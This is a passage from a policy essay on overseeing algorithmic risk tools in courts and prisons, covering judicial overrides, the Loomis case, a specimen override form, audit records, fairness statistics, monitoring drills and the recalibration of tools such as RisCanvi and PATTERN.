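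Kentucky replaced this checklist in July 2013, but later research elsewhere also links uneven results to judges who depart from release advice. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed the recommendations released over three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, yet the defendants assigned to both groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

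This is good evidence for a default of release, but it also means a fair tool can lead to unfair decisions. A court that checks only the tool's output for unreasonable differential treatment would miss a gap that comes from the overrides.

### Reasons for departing, for following, or for both

Kentucky required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the default. This supports the default and creates a record of suspected errors, but it also makes following the default the easier option for a tired judge. Requiring reasons only from judges who follow the default would make them look at the tool's inputs before relying on them, but a judge could avoid the extra work by always departing.

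Requiring judges to give reasons whether they follow or override the tool removes the incentive to choose whichever option needs no explanation. Writing reasons takes time, though, and judges may paste in the same sentence whatever they decide. Having them choose a ground from a fixed list and add one fact from the case file limits both problems. "Flight risk" would not be enough, because it states a conclusion without the fact behind it.

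The fact a judge relies on to override the tool matters because she may be counting it twice. Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from recommendations because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. If a tool already adds points for earlier convictions, a judge who detains someone because of those convictions may be counting them again. Or she may believe that the tool gives them too little weight, which is a legitimate reason to disagree with it. The form should show whether the tool already uses the fact and let the judge say whether she thinks the tool gives it too little weight.

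A judge's reasons for an override also help show whether the prediction was bad or the judge had a different aim. Virginia has given judges risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s, partly to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how sentences changed and when judges departed from the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black defendants received longer sentences than expected from the advice. In a simulation, following every recommendation to avoid prison would have shortened sentences and lowered incarceration, with slightly more reoffending.

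Overrides based on a defendant's youth are difficult to evaluate. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk score rates them as higher risk, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with them because they are less to blame. An evaluator who looks only at reoffending will record a lenient override as an error. If the law lets youth reduce a sentence, however, the judge has applied the law, and the override form needs to list youth as a ground. The law provides no similar justification for the longer sentences given to Black defendants.

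A later study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia found much less jail time where judges relied on the scores, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. The study also found that judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders when using the scores. So the scores may have had more effect than the earlier research suggested, without removing the racial gap.

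### What the parties see

The tenant in the bail example went free because his lawyer knew that the tool had counted two missed hearings and could prove where the summonses went. If she had seen only the score of 7, she would not have known what to correct. The parties are often the only people in court with both the knowledge and the motive to find a wrong input.

Lim and Akdemir's proposed summary would give Chinese litigants a similar chance. But disclosure may lead parties to argue at length about a score the judge was going to ignore, and a party who knows the formula may tailor the facts to it. Courts can limit the first problem by allowing objections only to a stated input or to the tool's suitability for the case. The second matters less for facts a court can verify, such as earlier convictions.

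In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how much a defendant may see of the tool that scored him. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part in it. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge referred to them when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

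Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described groups of offenders instead of him, and that the tool unlawfully took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the answers on his COMPAS report, even though he could not see how the formula weighed them. It also reasoned that a judge who considers a score along with other information has the discretion to disagree with it.

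The court barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. It also required pre-sentence reports to warn that the formula is secret, that scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders' risk too high.

These limits depend on the judge knowing how much the score influenced her. In *Loomis*, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but nobody could check, because he had not recorded a view before seeing the scores. A general warning about secrecy also doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

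### Whether an override makes a faulty tool acceptable

*Loomis* is open to an objection that applies to most rules on court AI. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Green argues that most research shows people cannot do this reliably, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the person overseeing the tool.

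Recent experiments support the second part of this argument. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm acting alone less fair than a human judge. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated joint decisions much like human ones. A court could therefore gain public trust by adding a judge even if that judge hardly reviews the output.

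Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance, which is evidence against the claim that judges rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations. But Green's argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a judge who ignores the tool, or departs from it for bad reasons, isn't overseeing it either. In the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, judges rejected more than half of the detention recommendations for high-risk defendants, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm.

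Some overrides do correct errors. Pruss cites a study of a Pennsylvania algorithm that helps call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The screeners reduced the algorithm's disparity between Black and white children by considering each family's wider circumstances and allowing for the tool's limits. In Virginia, young defendants would have received longer sentences if judges had always followed the scores. The few judges who beat the bail algorithm seem to have done so by using facts it did not have. These people knew something relevant that the tool left out, and they were free to act on it.

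Green would keep human judgment and require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the tool only after public review and approval. This seems right for courts too, because an override can protect the tenant whose lawyer found the old address without showing that the score is safe for the next tenant. A court should therefore never accept "the judge can always override it" as an answer to the pattern trigger.

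### Deciding simple cases without a judge

Dou and Dou instead argue for full automation in simple cases, which would leave no override, at least until somebody appealed. The proposal has some merit if judges add little to the result. In an undisputed claim for an unpaid loan, for example, a judge may only check the contract and the arithmetic.

Experiments with language models give it some support. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The model followed precedent however sympathetic the defendant was, while sympathy influenced the judges. Their follow-up with GPT-5, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), found that neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic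 party. Both models are now old, and their successors probably apply clear rules at least as well.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' own and were closer to the judges' average. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, but if the judges share a bias, a model can match their average by sharing it too. Repeated answers from one model are also likely to vary less than answers from 123 people.

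Chinese court policy rules out Dou and Dou's proposal. Principle 5 of the 2022 Opinions requires the judge to make the decision regardless of technical progress. Better test results would not remove this objection, because it is about responsibility. A court could formally comply by having a judge sign every automated decision, but that would be the minimal review that Green, and Chen and colleagues, warn about. Carrying out the proposal without such nominal review would require a change in the policy.

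A practical difficulty would remain even in countries without such a policy, because somebody has to decide which cases are simple before a judge has looked at them. The tenant's case looked simple until his lawyer produced proof of the old address. An automated loan case could likewise look undisputed because the borrower never received the claim. If a legislature allows automation, it should limit it to money claims where both parties have confirmed that they agree to it, and let either party get a new decision from a judge without proving an error.

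### A specimen override form

The judge fills in this form whether or not she follows the tool. She completes line 1 before the software shows any output, and the software fills in lines 2 and 3. The remaining lines should take a minute or two in a routine case. The court keeps the form for audits and may not use it to assess the judge's performance, since judges who fear for their careers will write whatever looks safest.

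The right-hand column shows the tenant's case. The second judge, who jailed another tenant with the same history, would have seen the missed hearings on line 3 and would have had to record on line 7 what she had checked.

| Line | What the form records | Completed example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provisional view | The decision the judge would make without the tool, and her main reason | Release; minor charge and no violence |
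| 2. Output | The tool, its version and what it recommended | Bail score, version 3: 7 out of 10, detention |
| 3. Main inputs | The facts that raised or lowered the output most | Two missed hearings |
| 4. Parties | Whether both sides saw lines 2 and 3, and any objection | Both saw them; the defence says the summonses went to an old address |
| 5. Decision | Follows the tool, departs from it, or did not use it | Departs: release |
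| 6. Ground | One of: wrong or outdated input; relevant fact the tool leaves out; wrong weight for a fact it includes; the law requires a different result; inputs checked and no reason to depart | Wrong or outdated input |
| 7. Supporting fact | The fact the judge relied on or checked, where it is in the file, and whether the tool already counts it | Tenancy records show that he moved out before the court posted either summons; the tool counts both hearings as missed |
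| 8. Influence | Whether the output changed the view on line 1, and why | No |
| 9. Other cases | Whether the same error could affect other people; if so, the operator receives a copy | Yes, anyone who moved before the court posted a summons |

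## Recording, monitoring and auditing

Each override form records what one judge did with one output. To tell whether a tool meets the pattern trigger, a court has to combine thousands of these forms with data that judges don't enter, such as the exact score and what the defendant did afterwards. If the court starts collecting that data only after someone complains, much of it will already be lost.

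### What to record in each case

Catalonia's prison service has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate prisoners' risk of self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of their sentence, and reoffending. Judges considering parole receive its conclusions in a report on the prisoner, according to *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024).

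The Catalan justice department commissioned the audit reported in Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024). The auditors received 220,672 assessments that gave the risk level (low, medium or high) but not the score behind it, so they had to rebuild the formulas from old documents. Their version disagreed with the live system in 0.3% to 8% of assessments, depending on which risk was being assessed. They also found that one live formula used a cut-off of 0.97 where the documents gave 3.20, so an audit of the documents alone would have tested a version of the tool that was not in use.

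A record that avoids these problems has eight parts. The software can fill in most of them by itself.

| What to record | What an auditor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Case number, court and the person's groups, with the groups stored separately | Comparing groups and linking the case to later events |
| Tool version, cut-off and, for a language model, its instructions | Knowing which tool produced the output |
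| Inputs, exactly as the tool received them | Finding wrong inputs and running the case again |
| Output: the raw score or full draft, and what the screen displayed | Testing other cut-offs, and comparing a draft with the signed judgment |
| Times of the provisional view, the display of the output and the decision | Checking that the judge formed a view first, and how long she looked |
| The judge's decision and reasons, from the override form | Separating her contribution from the tool's |
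| Cases in which nobody ran the tool, or it failed | Seeing whom the statistics leave out |
| Later events, with dates: release, missed hearing, arrest, conviction, successful appeal | Calculating error rates |

The row on unused tools is easy to forget. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners in Catalonia were involved in a violent incident between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. Error rates calculated from assessments alone leave these people out.

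Courts should record the dates of later events, such as arrests and missed hearings, because a gap between groups may take time to appear. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) looked for racial differences in reoffending among people whom COMPAS had put in the same risk group. In the low-risk group, a difference became detectable only after about nine months, so a court that recorded outcomes once, at six months, would have missed it. Courts should also record missed hearings separately from arrests, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in missed hearings, which depend less on policing.

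How long a court should keep records depends on how long an audit takes. Brazil's National Council of Justice lets courts that cannot store everything delete a model's training data one year after replacing the model. Courts have to keep case records much longer, because a small court may need three years to collect enough cases and two more to learn the outcomes. A sensible minimum is six years or until the sentence ends, whichever is later. The court should also keep each old version of the tool in working order. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract has to guarantee this, since suppliers retire old models.

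Such a file is sensitive for both defendants and judges, and judges need separate rules to protect them. Dribia Data Research replaced prisoners' identity numbers with codes computed from those numbers, so the auditors could still link records. A court that does this should include a secret key in the computation. Otherwise, anyone with the codes could recover the identity numbers by computing the code for every possible number and comparing the results.

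### Reading override rates

An override rate near zero may mean that the tool is nearly always right or that judges have stopped checking it, while a high rate may mean that the tool is bad or that judges are ignoring a good one.

*Automating (In)Justice*, another audit of RisCanvi, by the auditing organisation Eticas, found that staff changed the tool's result in fewer than 5% of cases. Eticas took this as a sign that human oversight was missing. The rate alone doesn't prove that, but the tool's errors make it more plausible. In Dribia Data Research's sample, the full version rated as high risk only 19% of the people who later reoffended. Staff therefore had plenty of errors to correct, though they could not necessarily have recognised them in advance.

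Recording the judge's provisional view on the override form makes the override rate easier to interpret. Suppose judges decide 1,000 bail cases, and their provisional view differs from the tool's recommendation in 150. They keep their own view in 120 of these and adopt the tool's in 30. The override rate is 12%, and judges give way in one disagreement out of five. In another court, an override rate of zero could mean that the judges' provisional views never differed from the tool's recommendations, so the tool changed no decisions, or that they differed in 150 cases and the judges gave way every time.

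The court should also calculate the rate separately for recommendations to release and to detain. A harsh judge's overrides are harder to check than a lenient judge's, because the court can see what people do after they are released but not what detained people would have done if released.

### Splitting a disparity between the tool and the judges

When judges override an AI tool at different rates for different groups of defendants, they may be adding to a disparity or reducing it, even if the groups have the same mix of charges and criminal records.

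| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends detention | 30% | 20% |
| Judges detain when the tool recommends detention | 80% | 60% |
| Judges detain when the tool recommends release | 10% | 5% |
| Detained in the end | 31% | 16% |

The last row is calculated from the others. For group A, it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. The final gap is 15 percentage points, and the court wants to know how much of it comes from the tool.

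If judges treated group A's recommendations as they now treat group B's, they would detain 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5% of group A. That is 5.5 percentage points more than group B, and the difference can come only from the tool.

Suppose instead that the tool recommended detention for group A only as often as for group B, but judges responded to group A's recommendations as they do now. They would detain 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of group A, and the remaining gap of 8 points would come from the judges. The other 1.5 points come from the combination, because the tool recommends detention more often for group A and judges also follow those recommendations more often.

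Repairing the tool would therefore remove 7 of the 15 points. An audit of the tool alone would have reported a 10-point gap and missed the larger part of the problem.

The judges' share of a disparity can also be negative, meaning that they reduce it, as Pennsylvania call screeners did with their algorithm's racial disparity. Their case also shows the value of keeping data and code. The county sent the researchers updated data on 27 April 2022. Within two days, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues had repeated every quantitative analysis, and the main findings held (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, 2022).

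This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that judges would keep their habits if the tool changed. In a laboratory experiment reported in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021), predictions that used gender information reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions. An auditor who looked only at the predictions might have removed that information and made the decisions less equal. The court therefore has to measure the final decisions again after any repair.

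The split also does not show whether the court would do better without the tool. Testing that requires a trial that withholds the output in some cases. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions by staff alone, by staff with an algorithm, and by the algorithm alone. Staff with the algorithm produced smaller disparities than either did alone. The results for staff, with and without the algorithm, came directly from the data, but those for the algorithm alone had to be estimated.

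### How many cases detection takes

Small courts can rarely detect a pattern by themselves. If the true false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people who did not reoffend that a court needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a tool with equal rates would fail the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. For rates of 10% and 15%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group.

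| True false positive rates | People needed per group | Wait at 20 people a month per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 10 months |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 | 2 years and 10 months |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 | 16 years |

If the court follows each person for two years before counting them as a non-reoffender, it will take nearly five years to detect the 5-point gap, and it will probably have replaced the tool by then.

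The remedy is to pool data. Thirty courts of this size would collect 680 people per group in less than two months, though they would still have to wait for the outcomes. They should pool only cases that used the same version of the tool and the same cut-off. They should also compare the groups within each court before averaging the results, because otherwise a difference between courts can look like a difference between groups. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 30% of both groups in a city court and 10% of both groups in a rural one. If 80% of group A's cases are in the city court and 80% of group B's are in the rural court, the pooled rates are 26% and 14%, even though the two groups have equal rates within each court.

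Pooling may not be enough for small minorities or rare events. Dribia Data Research left out any comparison in which a group had fewer than 30 people who reoffended. This is statistically reasonable, but the court shouldn't treat an omitted group as having passed. Under the specimen pattern clause, an untested group is a reason for the operator to find better evidence.

### Checking every month without false alarms

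A court that monitors a tool will want to check the figures regularly, but ordinary significance tests don't correct for repeated checks. If the court tests each month's new cases at the 5% level, a tool with equal rates has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Testing all the cases collected so far causes fewer false alarms, because the monthly samples overlap. But ten such tests still raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, and each further test raises it more.

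The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of planned tests, so that each of twelve monthly tests uses a level of about 0.4%. This works, but the court has to fix the number of tests in advance, and it needs more cases to detect the same gap than it would without the correction.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one based on an imaginary sceptic who bets that the tool treats two groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1. Each round uses one person from each group, neither of whom reoffended. Before she sees whether the tool flagged them, she chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, based on earlier rounds. Her wealth is then multiplied by

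1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)

where Y is 1 if the tool flagged the person and 0 if it did not. With a stake of 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% when the tool flags only the person from group A and shrinks by 20% when it flags only the person from group B. Otherwise it stays the same. If group A alone is flagged in four of a month's 20 pairs and group B alone in one, her wealth rises to 1.2⁴ × 0.8, or about 1.66.

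If the tool's rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, and the sceptic's wealth stays at 1 on average whatever stakes she chooses. If many such sceptics each stopped on reaching 20, and more than one in twenty got there, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible with fair bets. So the chance that a fair tool ever sets off an alarm at 20 is at most 5%, however often the court checks. To limit the chance of a false alarm to a different level α, the court sets the alarm at 1/α.

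The method loses some speed when the gap is small. With rates of 15% and 10%, a sceptic who knew the best stake (about 0.23) would have an even chance of reaching 20 after roughly 400 pairs and an 80% chance after roughly 800. A real auditor has to learn the stake from the data and needs more pairs. The alarm comes sooner when the gap is large. With rates of 30% and 10% and a stake of 0.5, it takes about 50 pairs on average, which a court with 20 pairs a month would collect in less than three months.

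An alarm shows only that the gap is not zero, whereas the specimen clause requires a gap of 5 points. Chugg and colleagues also offer a version that tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerated size. Their methods can be used on a model that changes during the audit, but they tested them on credit, census and insurance data, not court cases. No sequential test can recover the missing outcomes of people in detention. A court can get faster warnings by applying the same method to the share of each group that the tool flags, which the court knows the same day.

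### Who should audit

An auditor needs access to the records, enough statistical skill to use them, and no strong reason to prefer a particular result. Auditors who meet all three conditions are hard to find.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's own staff | Everything, at once | Know the cases; few are statisticians | May be checking a tool they chose |
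| A judicial council | Many courts, so it can pool data | Can afford specialists | May have built or promoted the tool |
| An outside firm under contract | Whatever the contract allows | Statistics more than court practice | The client pays and may control publication |
| An outside group without permission | Public data and interviews | Varies | May depend on attention for funding |

Internal checks can easily fail to test whether an AI tool suits its task or treats people equally. Since October 2025, judges and staff in New York's state courts may use only generative AI that the courts' technology division has approved. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) explains that approval means a product is technologically safe, not necessarily suitable for a particular task. The division also tested one chatbot with more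 than 200 people for two months and received mostly positive feedback. That feedback is useful for deciding whether to buy the chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot treats people equally.

A judicial council is the natural body to pool data and set a common method, as Brazil's national committee is supposed to do. The conflict of interest is more serious when the council also urges courts to use more AI, because an unfavourable audit would embarrass the council too.

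Two outside auditors examined RisCanvi, one with permission and one without. Dribia Data Research had permission and found the wrong cut-off by reading the source code. It also found that the code had no documentation and that any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. Eticas did not see the code. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and used public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. It found that many prisoners did not know about the tool and many professionals did not understand how it worked, which a database of scores would not show.

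Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair, but Dribia Data Research found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version. It did report exceptions in the ten-question screening version. Among people who went on to harm themselves, that version missed women 1.34 times as often as men.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Dribia Data Research counted a disparity as bias if a historically disadvantaged group's error rate was more than 1.2 times the other group's. In the full version, Spanish prisoners who did not reoffend were wrongly rated high risk nearly twice as often as foreign ones. Dribia did not count this as bias because the disadvantage fell on the majority. The specimen clause would cover a gap in either direction, but it measures the gap in percentage points. The overall false positive rate was only 6.4%, so this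 gap was probably below the clause's threshold of 5 points. Because the same figures can fail a test based on ratios and pass one based on differences, a court should choose the test before the audit begins.

Desmarais reports that Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's design, replied to Eticas that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015. This is only partly right. According to Dribia Data Research, the formulas for general reoffending and for breaking the terms of a sentence date from 2017, but the other three still use weights from 2010. Both audits also had little evidence on reoffending after release, and better access could not have supplied outcomes that nobody had collected. Dribia Data Research relied on a file of 3,562 people released in 2015, apparently the same group that Eticas used, and 855 of them had no recorded risk factors.

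The justice department later told Ara that its audit had found a "robust predictive capacity" and that the tool was right 75% to 80% of the time. The audit did find that RisCanvi predicts about as well as comparable tools abroad, but it also warned against relying on overall accuracy and called for public code, systematic collection of outcomes, and a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months. Anyone who read only the department's summary would have missed these points, so the contract for any outside audit should require full publication, including findings the client dislikes.

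Dribia Data Research also trained a replacement model and recommended that the department adopt a similar one. This may have been good advice, but a court should bar its auditor from supplying the next tool, because an auditor who hopes to sell a replacement has a reason to find the current tool outdated.

Catalonia has published an audit of RisCanvi. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the tool had no external audit in its first eleven years (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*), although Dribia Data Research mentions an external review in 2017. Less has been published elsewhere in Spain. Prisons there use an instrument from the early 1990s that nobody has updated, according to Julià-Pijoan's *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse* (2026). El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco* (2026)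 reports that the Basque government's public register lists 17 systems and shows no audit for any of them. The register omits the police's risk-scoring tools.

A reasonable arrangement is for court staff to run the monthly checks, the judicial council to pool the results at least once a year, and an outside auditor to examine the tool every two or three years and after any serious alarm. The outside auditor should interview defendants and judges as well as analyse the records.

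### Drills and planted errors

If a monitoring system has never raised an alarm, the AI tool may be working well or the monitoring system may be broken. The court can find out which by deliberately planting errors and checking who notices them.

The statistical monitor is the easiest part to test. The operator copies a year of records, changes some of one group's scores to create a 10-point gap, and counts how many cases the monitor processes before the alarm goes off. The operator then shuffles the group labels, which removes any real link between group and score, and runs the monitor again a few hundred times. The alarm should go off in no more than about 5% of these runs.

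Testing whether judges catch errors takes more care. Courts should not plant a wrong score in a live case, because the defendant could go to jail over it. They can instead take closed files, change one input in each (such as adding a missed hearing that never happened), and mix them with unaltered files in regular practice sessions. The results help to interpret a low override rate. If judges override 2% of real recommendations, the low rate probably reflects a good tool if they catch 18 of 20 planted errors, but probably not if they catch only 3. Twenty altered files give only a rough estimate, since catching 18 is compatible with a true detection rate from 68% to 99%. Judges are also likely to be more alert in practice sessions than during a busy court day, so their detection rate in real cases may be lower.

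A third kind of drill tests whether the court responds to reported errors. A clerk who knows about the exercise reports the same invented error in five practice files. Under the specimen disorder clause, this should start a review within ten working days. An observer notes when somebody reads the report, whether the operator can produce the records, and whether anyone can reach the person with authority to act. The operator also picks 50 old cases at random and runs them again with the recorded version and inputs. If a fixed formula returns a different score, or a language model's answers vary more than they used to, the records are incomplete or somebody has changed the tool without saying so.

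Once a year, the court should also hold a practice day on which judges decide closed cases without the tool. Judges who have used it for years may be slower than expected, and the court should find this out before a real suspension. The operator should publish the results of each drill, fix what failed and repeat that part within a few months. It must keep the practice files out of the monitoring data, or the planted errors will be counted in next year's statistics.

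## Recalibrating a tool

When an audit or a drill shows that a tool is at fault, the court should normally choose the smallest change that corrects the fault, because a larger one takes longer to test and alters the output for people the fault never affected. The table starts with the smallest change.

| Change | What the court alters | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The labels and explanations on the judge's screen | Judges misread a sound score |
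| Cut-offs | The score at which a label or recommendation changes | The tool flags too many people, or too few |
| Adjustment to the local base rate | Every predicted probability, but not the order in which people rank | The tool comes from a place where the predicted event is more or less common |
| Removal of an input | The facts the tool counts | A fact is unreliable, or mainly reveals someone's group |
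| Retraining | The weight of every input | The weights come from old or faulty data |
| Replacement | The whole tool | No change to the existing tool is enough |

This order reflects how much of the software changes, but a small change can still affect many defendants. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to the existing risk levels changed many bail decisions. Even a new label therefore needs testing before judges see it.

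One step can also require another. If a court removes missed hearings from its bail score, for example, the weights on other inputs may no longer be right, because inputs such as age may carry some of the same information. The court may then have to retrain the tool as well.

### Correcting predictions that are too high

Suppose a court buys a bail risk tool that another city developed. The tool estimates that defendants have, on average, a 30% risk of missing a hearing, but only 20% of them miss one.

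Subtracting 10 percentage points from every score would not work, since a defendant with a 5% risk would end up below zero. The usual method shifts the log-odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The shift is the difference between the log-odds of the actual rate and those of the predicted rate:

ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −1.39 + 0.85 = −0.54

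A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. The shift lowers this to −0.54, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.54), or about 37%. A score of 10% becomes about 6%.

This is only a first approximation, because shifting every score by −0.54 does not bring the average to exactly 20%. If half the defendants score 10% and half score 50%, the new average is 21.5%. The court would have to try slightly larger shifts. In this example, a shift of −0.64 works, and it changes a score of 50% to about 34.5%.

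The method assumes that the tool overestimates the odds by the same factor at every score. If only the high scores are inflated, shifting every score by the same amount will make the low ones too low. The 30% also has to be the average prediction for the people the court released, not for everyone the tool scored, because the court knows only the released people's outcomes.

A shift changes who gets flagged, even though it can look like a purely technical correction. If the tool recommends detention at 40% or above and the court keeps that cut-off, a shift of −0.54 has the same effect as raising the cut-off to about 53% on the old scale. The court should decide whether it wants that result. The shift also leaves everyone in the same order, so it cannot correct the position of a group that the tool ranks too high.

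### Three changes to a federal prison tool

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) scores people in US federal prisons for their risk of reoffending. Prison staff use it rather than judges, so it isn't a court AI tool, but its official reviews document several recalibrations in unusual detail. Prisoners it rates as minimum or low risk can earn time credits faster and, if eligible, use them to move early to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release.

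The Department of Justice first changed the tool's inputs. After public comment on the original 2019 version, it dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, which it believed made racial disparities worse, and added inputs that prisoners can change, such as the time since their last disciplinary report. Accuracy fell only slightly, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). For general reoffending by men, the chance that a random reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender fell from 80% to 79%. This comparison doesn't show how much the two dropped inputs contributed, because the new ones may have made up for their loss.

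Outside consultants then found errors in the data behind the weights. An input for completed programmes had counted everyone who took part, including those who did not finish. Correcting the data changed 37 of 60 possible item weights and moved about 10% of prisoners to a different risk level. Between 4% and 5% moved between low and medium risk, which affects their credits.

The same review found a larger problem that new weights could not have fixed. Staff were filling in the forms by hand, and more than 20% of prisoners had a recorded risk level that differed from the one the Bureau of Prisons' own software calculated. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. A court that doubts its tool's accuracy should likewise check the inputs before changing the weights.

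In April 2022 the Attorney General ordered new cut-offs for the general tool, to take effect with the corrected weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) lists the aims as increasing opportunities to earn credits, reducing racial disparities and maintaining public safety. For women, the top of the low-risk band rose from 34 points to 38, and the share classified as minimum or low risk rose from 78.3% to 83.2%. The new cut-offs had a larger effect on men.

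| Men, general tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum or low risk, all men | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| Minimum or low risk, white men | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Minimum or low risk, Black men | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| False positive rate, white men | 24% | 19% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50% | 41% |
| False negative rate, white men | 28% | 37% |
| False negative rate, Black men | 14% | 23% |

The first three rows apply both sets of cut-offs to the same people. The error rates compare men released in fiscal year 2017 with men released in fiscal year 2019, so part of the change may come from differences between the two groups. The later figures are from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

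The new cut-offs helped many prisoners, including many Black men, but did little to narrow the racial gap. The gap between the shares of white and Black men rated minimum or low risk shrank from 24.0 percentage points to 22.1. The ratio of the two shares fell from 1.76 to 1.51, which looks like a bigger improvement. (The Department's table gives 1.42, which doesn't match its own percentages.) The gap in false positive rates is still 22 points, more than four times the threshold in the specimen pattern clause. The new cut-offs also make the tool miss a larger share of the men who reoffend, by about 9 points in both groups.

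The Department kept the old cut-offs for a separate score that predicts violent reoffending. A prisoner gets whichever of the two risk levels is higher, so the violence score can keep him out of the lower-risk group even if the new cut-offs would put him there. It alone kept out about 1% of men released in 2014 and 2015, and 4.5% of those released in 2019, under the new cut-offs. Using the higher level is a reasonable safeguard, but it means the 55.2% in the table overstates how many men benefit. Anyone who relaxes the cut-offs for one score should check how many people another score still keeps at a higher risk level.

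Moving the cut-offs also could not correct the scores. Black men in the 2017 group were about 3 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, and in the 2019 group the difference was more than 6 points. But Black men were about 5 points more likely to reoffend violently than white men with the same violence score. The Bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on measuring reoffending by new convictions instead of arrests, which might remove part of the bias in the general score.

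The Bureau still uses PATTERN across the federal prison system. The corrected version, 1.3, has been in use since May 2022 and was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The Department's duty to report to Congress each year on the law behind PATTERN expired in 2025.

### Separate cut-offs for separate groups

PATTERN applies the same cut-offs to every racial group. To close the gap in false positive rates between groups, a court could instead move the cut-off for only one group.

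Take the two groups of 1,000 people used earlier, and raise group A's cut-off until the tool flags 60 non-reoffenders and 150 reoffenders.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 270 | 150 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 180 | 60 | 80 |
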